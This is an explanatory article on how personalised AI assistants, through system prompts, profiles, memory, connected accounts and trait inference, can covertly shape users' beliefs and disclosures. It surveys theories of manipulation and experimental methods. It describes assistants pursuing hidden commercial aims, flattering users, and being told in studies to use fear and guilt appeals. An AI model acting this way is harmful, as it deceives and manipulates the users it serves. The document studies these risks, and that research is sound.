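# How Personalised AI Assistants Can Influence What Users Believe and Reveal Without Their Awareness

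## What a personalised assistant is and what it knows about its user

A personalised AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, and adapts its answers to information it holds or infers about the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a familiar example. Such an assistant supplies wording, selects facts and records what users tell it, so it can affect what they believe, what they choose and how much they reveal, sometimes without their noticing. Researchers have only recently begun to measure these effects in experiments.

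Earlier assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa did narrower jobs, like transcribing speech and working out which command the speaker meant. Current ones run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) defined an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. They argued that a high degree of personalisation could make assistants especially helpful but also leaves people open to inappropriate influence. Researchers had already raised this concern about recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product) and targeted advertising.

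### How an assistant comes to fit one user

Developers do not normally train a separate model for each person. The same model serves everyone, and the difference lies in the text that accompanies the user's message. Software around the model gathers what it has on file about the user and places it alongside the question, and the model produces its answer from the whole. (Developers can also adjust the model itself to one person's preferences, a technique known as fine-tuning.)

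A hypothetical user who has slept badly for weeks tells an assistant late one evening that they keep waking at three in the morning, and asks what to do. With no other information, the assistant gives standard advice: a regular bedtime, less caffeine, a dark room, and seeing a doctor if the problem continues. Each kind of added information can change that advice.

One kind, the *system prompt*, has nothing to do with the user. It is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the assistant gives to the model, and users do not usually see it. Suppose the poor sleeper is using a chat window on a mattress retailer's website, and the retailer has instructed the model to bring up its mattresses whenever a customer mentions a bad night. The answer would then suggest a mattress first and a doctor last. With a health insurer's system prompt, the same question might get these suggestions in the opposite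 order.

System prompts also affect how an assistant talks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an assistant about their relationships over several days. In a pilot with 119 participants, the researchers saw the model making some conversations more emotional, so they added a few sentences to its instructions telling it not to, which made the assistant calmer in the main study.

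A *profile* consists of facts about the user that the assistant gets from outside the conversation, such as age, occupation or personality. Akbulut and colleagues built theirs from a questionnaire on demographics, psychological traits, life events and hobbies, which took participants a median of 26 minutes. Another language model turned the answers into a prose summary, changing a score for "need for cognition", for example, into "likes mental challenges". For one group of participants, the researchers put this summary into the assistant's system prompt. They had presented the questionnaire as an eligibility check and explained its purpose only afterwards, so participants did not know when they answered that an assistant could be given the information. If the poor sleeper's profile shows rotating night shifts, advice about a regular bedtime is useless and a good assistant will drop it. If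 it shows an anxious temperament, the assistant may give the same facts in a more soothing tone.

*Memory* is a record of earlier conversations that the assistant consults in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved facts during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version also updates memories over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore is later revised to say that the trip has happened.

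OpenAI illustrates the effect of memory with a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested the waterfront, Chinatown, and either gardens or the beaches of Sentosa. When its memory included that the user likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating, it suggested a bird park and a night safari, moved the hawker centres (open-air food halls) down the list and advised skipping Sentosa. This answer began by listing the remembered facts, so the user could see the reasons for its suggestions, but an assistant can use the same facts without mentioning them.

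For the poor sleeper, memory might include a remark from three weeks ago about drinking coffee after dinner, and the answer would start with that. It might also include a work deadline that has since passed, and the assistant might attribute the poor sleep to that. Condensing can also distort what the user said, so a joke about a glass of wine could be stored as "drinks to fall asleep". ChatGPT users can read and correct a page about what the system has stored, but it shows only a condensed version.

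*Connected accounts* let the assistant draw on email, calendars and other services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail message arrives or when someone posts in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. ChatGPT can also work on some websites after the user signs in, and the session may stay open for later tasks. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user has opened to them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as spotting a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or starting a refund request once the user approves. An assistant with this access could find the six o'clock calls in the poor sleeper's calendar and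 offer to move them, or fill a basket with blackout blinds. It would then be acting on the problem as well as giving advice, so its choice of shop would matter.

The last route is *trait inference*, in which the model draws conclusions about the user that the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from memory, which it describes as holding facts extracted from what the user wrote. In the paper's example, an employee asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. The employee has said nothing about their job, health or relationship with their manager, but a model can plausibly guess all three because it has general knowledge of how people write to managers.

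Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that runs this process on a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows the results. It first extracts observations, then generates inferences about identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals, each with a confidence score. In one example, a user who is off sick offers to send a client some work that night, and the tool infers with 78 per cent confidence that the user may feel under pressure to work while ill. The output shows what a model can infer from such histories, but not what ChatGPT itself infers in ordinary use.

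A model might infer from the hour and phrasing of the message that the poor sleeper is depressed, short of money, or unhappy at home. Its answer could then lean towards counselling or cheaper remedies without saying why. The guess may also be wrong, and a user who never sees it has no chance to correct it.

### Whose interests the answer can serve

The user in the example wants to sleep. The *model developer*, which trains the language model, wants people to keep using it and paying for it, and can be under considerable pressure to earn money. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. The *deploying company*, here the mattress retailer, offers the model to customers, writes the system prompt and wants to make a sale. An *advertiser* pays for a place in or near the conversation and wants the user's attention or money. One firm can fill several of these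 roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT, deploys it to the public and, as Monteiro and colleagues note, has introduced advertisements personalised to the conversation.

These interests often coincide. A new mattress may be what the poor sleeper needs, and a user who gets good advice is likely to come back. The problem arises when the interests diverge and the user cannot tell. A *hidden aim* is a goal that the assistant pursues without the user having been told about it, such as selling one brand of mattress. The assistant can pursue this goal without saying anything false, since the order of its suggestions may be enough.

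Gabriel and colleagues add society at large to the parties with a claim on how assistants behave. Users appear to distinguish between the companies involved. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were generally at ease with the provider using such inferences, but markedly less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. The sample is too small to represent the public, but the answers suggest that people object less to an assistant knowing things about them than to others using that knowledge.

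### How many people use such assistants

In early November 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, as saying that the service had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Fry also said its volume of search-like queries was about a fifth of Google's, though OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In 2026 surveys cited by Akbulut and colleagues, around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI daily.

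None of these figures counts the people whose assistant has a memory. The best available guide is probably OpenAI's statement that it is applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users". It released the 2026 system first to paying subscribers in the United States and planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks. Agents with access to personal accounts have fewer users so far, but the number is growing. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, which had previously required a $100 monthly plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. It also enables Dots by default for its large corporate customers. Dots compete with Muse, an assistant from Meta.

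### Two things called disclosure

Writers on this subject use "disclosure" in two senses. Psychologists mean what a person reveals about themselves. In research on friendship, they distinguish its breadth (how many topics it covers, and in how much detail) from its depth (how intimate the information is), and chatbot researchers have adopted both measures. Lawyers and regulators mean what a company tells its customers, for example that an article is sponsored or that the voice on the phone is a machine's.

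*Self-disclosure* here means only what users reveal about themselves to the assistant, as when the poor sleeper mentions the evening coffee. *Notice* means information given to the user about the assistant, such as a label, a warning or a statement of purpose. An example is a line under the answer stating that the retailer sells the recommended mattress. Much of the information used for personalisation comes from self-disclosure, and there are early signs that an assistant's memory in turn leads users to disclose more.

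### How to read the experiments

The study by Akbulut and colleagues illustrates the methods. For five days, 992 people talked with an assistant about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the assistant had a memory of the previous days' conversations, another had the questionnaire profile, and a third had no personal information.

The researchers used *random assignment*, which means that chance decided who got which version of the assistant. People who choose an assistant with memory may differ from those who avoid it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the assistant. The people whose assistant had no personal information formed the *control group*, the baseline for comparison. Participants with the memory version felt closer to the assistant as the days went by, but closeness rose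 at much the same rate in the control group, which suggests that the increase came from repeated use rather than memory.

Even a randomised comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups. On the first day, the memory group's assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on, yet the group reported following less of its advice than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the wording of the system prompt may explain this, since it already contained instructions on how to personalise.

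*Preregistration* means that researchers file their questions and planned analyses before they see the data. When a study measures dozens of outcomes, a few will appear to show an effect by chance, and a filed plan stops researchers from presenting those few as the ones they had set out to test. Akbulut and colleagues preregistered their main outcomes, reported where they departed from the plan and labelled their other analyses exploratory. Exploratory results are best treated as ideas to test in later studies.

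Over the five days, people with the profile version scored an average of 4.22 for closeness, and the control group scored 4.16. The published figures imply a 95 per cent *confidence interval* (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly −0.20 to 0.32 for that difference. The interval includes zero, so the study gives no good evidence that the profile made people feel closer. It also includes modest positive values, so the result cannot prove that the profile had no effect.

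To compare results from studies that use different scales, researchers often calculate a *standardised effect*, written *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants noticed the tailoring, rating the memory version as more personalised than the control version with a *d* of 0.67, and the profile version with a *d* of 0.79. For closeness, the difference between profile and control was 0.08. Akbulut and colleagues had planned their sample to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. Their *d* values for outcomes measured every day also need care when compared with those in other papers, because they divided by the spread left after allowing for lasting differences between people, which gives a larger *d* than the ordinary calculation.

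## What it means to be influenced without being aware of it

The participants in the five-day study could tell that their assistant had tailored its answers to them. A person can notice this without recognising what the advice was steering them toward or who stood to gain from it. Some distinctions that philosophers first drew for influence between people help separate these kinds of awareness.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

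*Influence* is any effect, intended or not, on what a person believes, wants, feels or does. For example, an answer that mentions coffee may make a user who sleeps badly want a cup, though nobody planned that.

*Rational persuasion* gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh. An assistant does this if it explains to the poor sleeper that caffeine stays in the body for hours and suggests having the last coffee at lunch. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. The mattress retailer's assistant would be manipulating a user if it had a profile showing that they were anxious and dwelt on the illnesses linked to poor sleep until they ordered a mattress at midnight. *Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, for example by citing an invented clinical trial of the mattress. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating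 Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can also play on someone's feelings without saying anything untrue.

*Nudging* changes how options are presented without removing any of them or changing what they cost. A sleep app nudges its users when it offers a bedtime reminder with the "yes" box already ticked. *Coercion* leaves a person only one acceptable option. A health insurer's assistant would be coercing a user if it threatened to cancel their cover unless they wore a sleep tracker. The user would give in because they understood the threat. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coercion, which leaves a person's capacity to decide intact, from manipulation, which compromises it.

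Real conversations mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Nudges are particularly hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. Some defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to phrase it somehow, so choosing the phrasing deliberately is not manipulative. The entry's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.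 Similarly, an assistant has to put something first in its answer, but that does not justify every reason for putting the mattress first.

### Four things a user can miss

A user who mistakes the mattress retailer's chat window for a neutral sleep adviser is unaware of its *aim*. Another user may know that it is there to sell mattresses but miss the *slant* in its output, failing to notice that the answer left out every free remedy.

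A user can notice the omission, discount the answer and feel unmoved, yet still have been influenced. For example, a user who used to blame work for their bad nights may now blame the bed, but believe they thought so all along. They are unaware of the *change in their own view*. A user who notices all of this may still not realise that the model could infer low mood from the hour and wording of their message. They are unaware of *what they have revealed or allowed the assistant to infer*.

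A user can be aware of one part of this process and miss the others. One user may realise that they have become less willing to see a doctor without connecting this to anything the assistant wrote. Another may notice that the assistant keeps recommending one brand and assume that the brand is good. A third may deliberately mention their anxiety without suspecting that it will shape a sales pitch a week later.

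Philosophers who think that manipulation must be hidden disagree about which of these things the target must be unaware of. Some of those the encyclopedia discusses require that the target does not understand how the influence works. Others require only that the manipulator's true intention is hidden, which corresponds to unawareness of the aim. Carroll and colleagues add that people may not know how an AI system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and they doubt that the same kind of ignorance matters in every context. A research participant who reports "the AI did not influence me" could therefore be unaware of any of several things, so experimenters need to test for each separately.

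### Why hidden influence might wrong someone

The best-known case against hidden influence online comes from the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. It can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy, or self-government, a deeper harm. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

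1. To judge an influence, and so accept, discount or resist it, a person must be able to notice it.
2. Hidden influence takes that ability away.
3. Taking it away undermines the person's government of their own life.

Many writers on manipulation assume that undermining someone's self-government wrongs them. If they are right, hidden influence wrongs people even when it does them no other harm. Shoppers who know that a salesman earns a commission can take that into account when they weigh his advice. Users can't do this if they don't know that their AI sleep adviser belongs to a mattress shop, so a decision that feels like their own is partly the shop's.

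One difficulty is that people don't notice most of what influences them, usually without harm. Smart clothes at a job interview make an impression even though they reveal hardly anything about what the candidate is like from day to day, and few people would call this manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may pay no attention to what the nurse is doing, but the nurse isn't hiding anything.

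These cases count against the second premise only if "hidden" means the same as "unnoticed". Susser and colleagues use "hidden" more narrowly, for influence that people "couldn't easily become aware of" even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. A passer-by who suddenly wants bread can look round and find the bakery. Someone asking an assistant about sleep cannot normally read the system prompt, and never sees the answer that a different profile would have produced. Read this way, the argument does not apply to everyday influence but still covers much of what a personalised assistant could do.

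Klenk's main objection is that manipulation can happen openly. In one example Klenk takes from other philosophers, a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes on holiday to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, an employee competing for a promotion drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic and offers her drinks, without hiding why, until she relapses. Carroll and colleagues would instead classify such cases as persuasion if the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and as coercion if the person knows about it but does not accept it. Neither description fits the colleague well, because she had the acceptable alternative of refusing and never came to think that drinking was a good idea.

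Klenk proposes that a manipulator is someone who does not care whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this carelessness, but dropped the word in *Rethinking Manipulation* because it suggested laziness rather than scheming. The open cases show that not all manipulation is hidden. They do not undermine the three premises, which concern only what is wrong with hidden influence, but they imply that bringing an influence into the open may not make it harmless. A companion chatbot that begged its user not to log off, for example, would be hiding very little. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) treat covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, and they also give guilt trips as the exception.

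Robert Noggle, another philosopher, finds the fault in the state of mind that the influence produces. In a 1996 paper that the encyclopedia summarises, he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice at hand. Manipulating people means trying to make their states of mind fall short of these standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account of manipulation, but argues against it. Nagging and emotional pressure are a problem for the account because they can work on people whose beliefs and feelings meet the standards. Noggle's 2025 version tries to include them by counting giving in against one's own better judgement as a mistake.

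Noggle's test and the hidden-influence test can give opposite results. If an assistant covertly steers someone to a true and useful belief, that person has no faulty state of mind but had no chance to judge the influence. The daughter in Klenk's example knows exactly what her father is doing but may still feel far more guilt than a trip to New York deserves. Measuring whether users are aware of an influence therefore does not show whether their thinking is sound, or vice versa.

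The third premise is harder to defend when the influence benefits its target. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to protect her self-government rather than undermine it. Defenders of the premise can reply that the friend overrides her judgement briefly but supports it in the long run, which explains why the act seems forgivable and why an honest argument would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

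Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation leaves people to make their own choices and that self-governing people would not always object to it, since courtship often depends on it. This is a good reason to doubt that every hidden influence is a grave wrong, but it is less convincing as a defence of a shop posing as a sleep adviser. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which helps to explain the difference. Two people on a date expect some artfulness from each other, but a person who asks for health advice does not expect a disguised sales pitch.

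### Can a program without intentions manipulate?

The three premises do not mention intention, but many definitions of manipulation require it, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything in the way a person does. One could conclude that software never manipulates anyone, or drop the requirement. The encyclopedia describes some positions in between, such as that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that it manipulates when its designers took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) likewise suggests that the intention can come from the designer, or that foreseeable harm can take its place, as in negligence law. The paper concedes that this approach becomes harder to apply when a system acts independently of the people who built it.

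Klenk's account works well here because a system can be indifferent to reasons without intending to manipulate anyone. A program that keeps whichever wording sells the most mattresses, whether or not the wording tells customers anything relevant, fits the description. Carroll and colleagues explain how a language model could come to behave this way without anyone wanting it to. The text it learns from, including novels, is full of people manipulating each other. Developers then train it further on human approval, which reinforces any wording that wins approval, even wrong answers that win it by sounding authoritative.

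Carroll and colleagues propose four criteria for discussing such systems: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the system's actions to its reward. If cheerful users give higher ratings, for example, one route from an assistant's answer to its reward passes through the user's mood, so the assistant has an incentive to affect that mood. It may not act on that incentive, either because it is not capable enough or because it has had too little training.

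A system can have *intent*, in their sense, without being conscious. It has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how to achieve some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances so that the old behaviour no longer affects people, and see whether the system finds another way to affect them. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But if the definition left out intent, a single harmful reply produced by chance would count as manipulation.

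*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The simplest test is to ask them whether they are aware of it, but the question itself can prompt them to say yes. *Harm* is usually judged by comparing how well off the person is with how well off they would have been if the system had not acted as it did. That requires estimating how their views would have developed anyway and deciding which changes are bad for them, a judgment on which people with different politics will disagree. Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four concepts into a definition. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people, so precautions are probably justified.

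### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* is a bad result, such as money wasted on a mattress or an untreated illness. *Process harm* is damage to a person's ability to make up their own mind, whatever the result. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm, while rational persuasion involves none but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

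They also list six mechanisms by which generative AI can persuade: building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changing how choices are presented. They rank deception and manipulative strategies highest for risk of process harm and personalisation lowest, because fitting a good argument to the listener respects the listener's reasoning. For example, it is reasonable to recommend the train to one traveller for its speed and to another for its low emissions. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, such as when fearmongering is aimed at someone prone to anxiety. They describe the ranking as a way to set priorities and "not an exact science".

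Conversation adds its own risks because an assistant can adjust its approach after every reply and, over a long exchange, shift a person's views in steps too small to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues also point out that humans review hardly any of these conversations. Gabriel and colleagues see a further risk in assistants' growing ability to act independently.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured process harm and outcome harm separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Process harm was measured by how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques, and outcome harm by how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed compared with those of people who had only read information cards. When the model used manipulative techniques more often, it was not consistently more successful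 at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The outcome measure also includes changes that came from good arguments, so it is only a rough guide to harm. Still, the result is a reason not to infer one kind of harm from the other. This also matters for regulation, because the European Union's ban on manipulative techniques applies only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### Some hard cases

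An assistant can give slanted advice without anyone intending it. For example, a developer might train a model on ratings from people who like confident answers, and the model might then recommend sleep remedies more firmly than the evidence warrants. A user who sleeps badly comes away certain that one of them will work. There is no hidden aim to discover, but the user has missed the slant and perhaps also how sure they have become. Training rewarded confidence, and it is unclear whether anything inside the model amounts to planning. If manipulation requires intent, this is probably not manipulation. On Klenk's account it could be, because training favoured the confident tone for pleasing people rather than informing them. Either way, the argument from self-government applies, because the user could not discount a bias they had no means of detecting. The developer is responsible, because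 they could have checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

In the next case, the aim is hidden and every statement is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to stop you from flying and tells you about real recent crashes. The retailer's assistant could tell the poor sleeper that old mattresses sag, that sagging mattresses can cause back pain and that pain wakes people up, without mentioning the after-dinner coffee recorded in its memory. A user who checked these facts would find nothing wrong. In Noggle's terms, the fault lies in the user's attention, which the assistant has drawn to the bed and away from the likelier cause. The seriousness of this depends largely on what the user knows about the aim. A customer who knows that the shop runs the assistant can treat the advice as a sales pitch and ask elsewhere, but one who believes the assistant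 is independent has no reason to look for what is missing.

Suppose a public health service instructs its assistant to steer every conversation about lasting insomnia towards seeing a doctor, without telling users. Many of them will be better off. For Susser and colleagues, the influence is still hidden, and a good outcome does not cancel the process harm. For Noggle, the method matters most. If the assistant gives the real reasons for seeing a doctor, it produces no faulty state of mind, but if it exaggerates the danger, the user becomes too afraid, even if the appointment turns out to be useful. When the reasons are real, the wrong seems slight and is easy to correct, since the service could state that it recommends a doctor to everyone who has slept badly for more than a month. If the steering would stop working once users knew about it, it probably wasn't working through reasons.

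The last case is a user who has read that assistants are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people and flatter them. The user suggests that their bad nights must come from a lack of evening exercise, the assistant calls this a perceptive idea, and the user goes to bed pleased. They would count as aware in a survey on whether assistants flatter people, yet they have missed this instance of it. Klenk's patient could have noticed the nurse by paying attention, but attention alone would not help this user, because praise for a good idea looks the same as praise for a bad one. To recognise the flattery, they would already need to know whether the idea was any good. They could present the idea as a stranger's suggestion in a new chat without memory, but doing this with every question would make the assistant hardly worth using.

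## How experiments measure influence and awareness

In most experiments on AI influence, participants rate a belief, often on a slider from 0 to 100, talk to a randomly assigned assistant, and then rate the belief again. The difference between the two ratings is the *belief shift*. A shift alone is weak evidence that the assistant influenced someone, because ratings also change when people have had time to think or place the slider slightly differently. Researchers therefore compare the average shift with that of a control group.

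What an experiment's comparison measures depends on what the control group did. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had its control group chat with an AI model about travel, to check that using a chatbot was not enough to change people's views on policy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group a neutral assistant, so its comparison measures what a hidden aim adds to ordinary advice. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation (Akbulut and colleagues) gave its control group information cards that favoured one side, as the model did, so its comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading and leaves out any influence the two share.

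People give up nothing when they report a new opinion on a rating scale, and they may never act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond, and measures both. Researchers typically test behaviour by asking participants to sign a petition or give up part of their pay. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, invited Americans to donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, and revealed only at the end that the group did not exist. The stakes are usually low. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the decision was about a £1 donation.

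### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests the mattress retailer's assistant on 400 people who sleep badly. They rate the statement "a new mattress would improve my sleep" from 0 to 100. Half of them then talk to the retailer's slanted assistant and half to a neutral one. Ratings rise by an average of 8 points in the slanted group and 2 in the control group, so the slant accounts for 6 points. If individual shifts have a spread (standard deviation) of 20 points, the standardised effect is

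*d* = (8 − 2) / 20 = 0.3.

This effect is a little above what researchers conventionally call small. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the average person in the slanted group moved further towards the mattress than about 62 per cent of the control group. With 200 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 points, so the slant very probably had some effect. It may have moved everyone by 6 points, or a fifth of them by 30 and the rest not at all, since both would produce the same average.

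The researcher then asks everyone whether the assistant was biased, and 15 per cent of the slanted group say yes. The researcher can't conclude that the other 85 per cent were influenced without noticing, because 10 per cent of the people who used the neutral assistant also wrongly called it biased. If the slanted group contains the same share of people who would call any assistant biased, only about 5 per cent of the group said yes because of the slant, and two-thirds of the yes answers are false alarms. With groups of this size, the interval for that 5-point difference runs from about −2 to 12, so the researcher cannot be sure that anyone detected the slant.

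The figure of 85 per cent is also wrong because people who said no did not necessarily miss the assistant's influence. The assistant may not have influenced some of them, and others may have noticed the slant but thought "biased" too harsh a word for a shop recommending its own goods.

### Testing what people noticed

Researchers test whether people noticed the *aim* by asking them what they think the assistant was trying to do. Shen and colleagues asked how manipulative the conversational partner had been, which they defined as pushing the user towards a hidden incentive. The definition ensures that everyone answers the same question, but it may also make people suspect manipulation they hadn't noticed. An open question avoids this, though people who noticed the aim may not think to mention it.

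Akbulut and colleagues instructed every chatbot to argue for one side. To test whether participants noticed the slant, the researchers asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy task, average ratings in the two AI groups were 3.50 and 3.70, above the midpoint. In the health task, they were 2.64 and 2.48. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive, so the lower ratings may reflect a poor opinion of it overall rather than a better ability to spot slanted health advice. Nobody rated a neutral chatbot, so it is also unknown how often participants would have rated one as slanted.

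*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) relies on a weaker test of awareness. Participants rated the chatbot meant to change their moral views about as likeable and convincing as the control chatbot, and the paper concludes from this that they were unaware of the influence. But people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to persuade them. Such ratings are also a poor guide to influence. Hewitt and colleagues' participants rated GPT-5 below other models on most qualities, yet it changed their views by about as much as the others did.

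When an assistant promotes particular products, such as certain titles to people shopping for books, researchers can run a more specific test by asking users which items it promoted. Guessing is the main problem, because if the assistant promoted one item out of five, about a fifth of the people who noticed nothing will still pick the right one. Others may work out the answer only when asked.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) asked 42 students who had used a gender-biased writing assistant whether they had noticed anything unusual, and none reported that they had. With a sample this small, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 7 per cent, and students who had no other version for comparison may not have found a steady slant unusual. The experiment also tested whether students recognised the assistant's effect on them, by comparing their ratings of its influence with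 what they wrote. Students with the biased assistant wrote more stereotyped texts than those with a neutral one, but rated its influence on their career recommendations no higher (3.50 against 3.71 out of 5). This comparison is better evidence of unawareness than the question about anything unusual, because it does not depend on students volunteering a suspicion.

Such comparisons work for groups but seldom for individuals. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy with a model said that it had changed their views. Researchers cannot check each person's answer, because they do not know what rating that person would have given the second time without the conversation. A participant whose rating rose by 5 points may well be right to report that the conversation changed nothing. For disclosure, researchers can at least count the personal facts in the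 chat log and compare the total with what users remember telling the assistant.

### Comparing those who noticed with those who did not

Once researchers know who reported bias, they can check whether noticing it protected those people. In the mattress experiment, suppose the 30 people in the slanted group who reported bias moved by 2 points on average, and the other 170 moved by 9. Noticing the slant would appear to have removed most of its effect.

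The comparison is unsound because participants were randomly assigned to the slanted assistant, but not to noticing the slant. The 30 who noticed may be habitual sceptics who would have resisted the advice anyway. They may have bought a new mattress last year, which would make them hard to persuade and quick to see that the advice was wrong. Or they may have found the assistant unconvincing first and called it biased as a result. Comparing the 30 with the control group doesn't help, because nobody knows which members of that group would have noticed the slant. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against dividing participants by something the experiment may have affected. A sounder method is to tell a random half of the participants about the slant.

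### Google DeepMind's test in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro in three domains. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements, one of which was more effective but more likely to cause side effects. In both AI groups, the model had a covert goal of winning the participant over to one option. The researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in one group, and not to deceive people or make things up in the other.

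The table covers participants who started on the opposite side from the one promoted. It shows the percentage who switched, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Task | Read one-sided cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model did best in finance. In health, the version with only a covert goal was no more effective than the cards, and it was significantly worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned towards the position it promoted. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging. The health cards may also have been more persuasive because they looked like reviews by ordinary users.

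Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 60 per cent of the people who had talked to the model about finance staked a real bonus on their investment strategy, against 52 per cent of those who had read the cards. In the policy task, about 40 per cent of those who had talked to the model signed a petition, against 34 per cent of those who had read the cards. There was no clear difference in donations to campaign groups or in either action in the health task. Results also varied by country, and Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more willing to act, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A result from one domain or country is therefore weak evidence about another.

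In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked it to use such techniques, and 8.8 per cent when they had not. The model had similar success either way, as the table shows. Within conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. No technique was significantly associated with behaviour.

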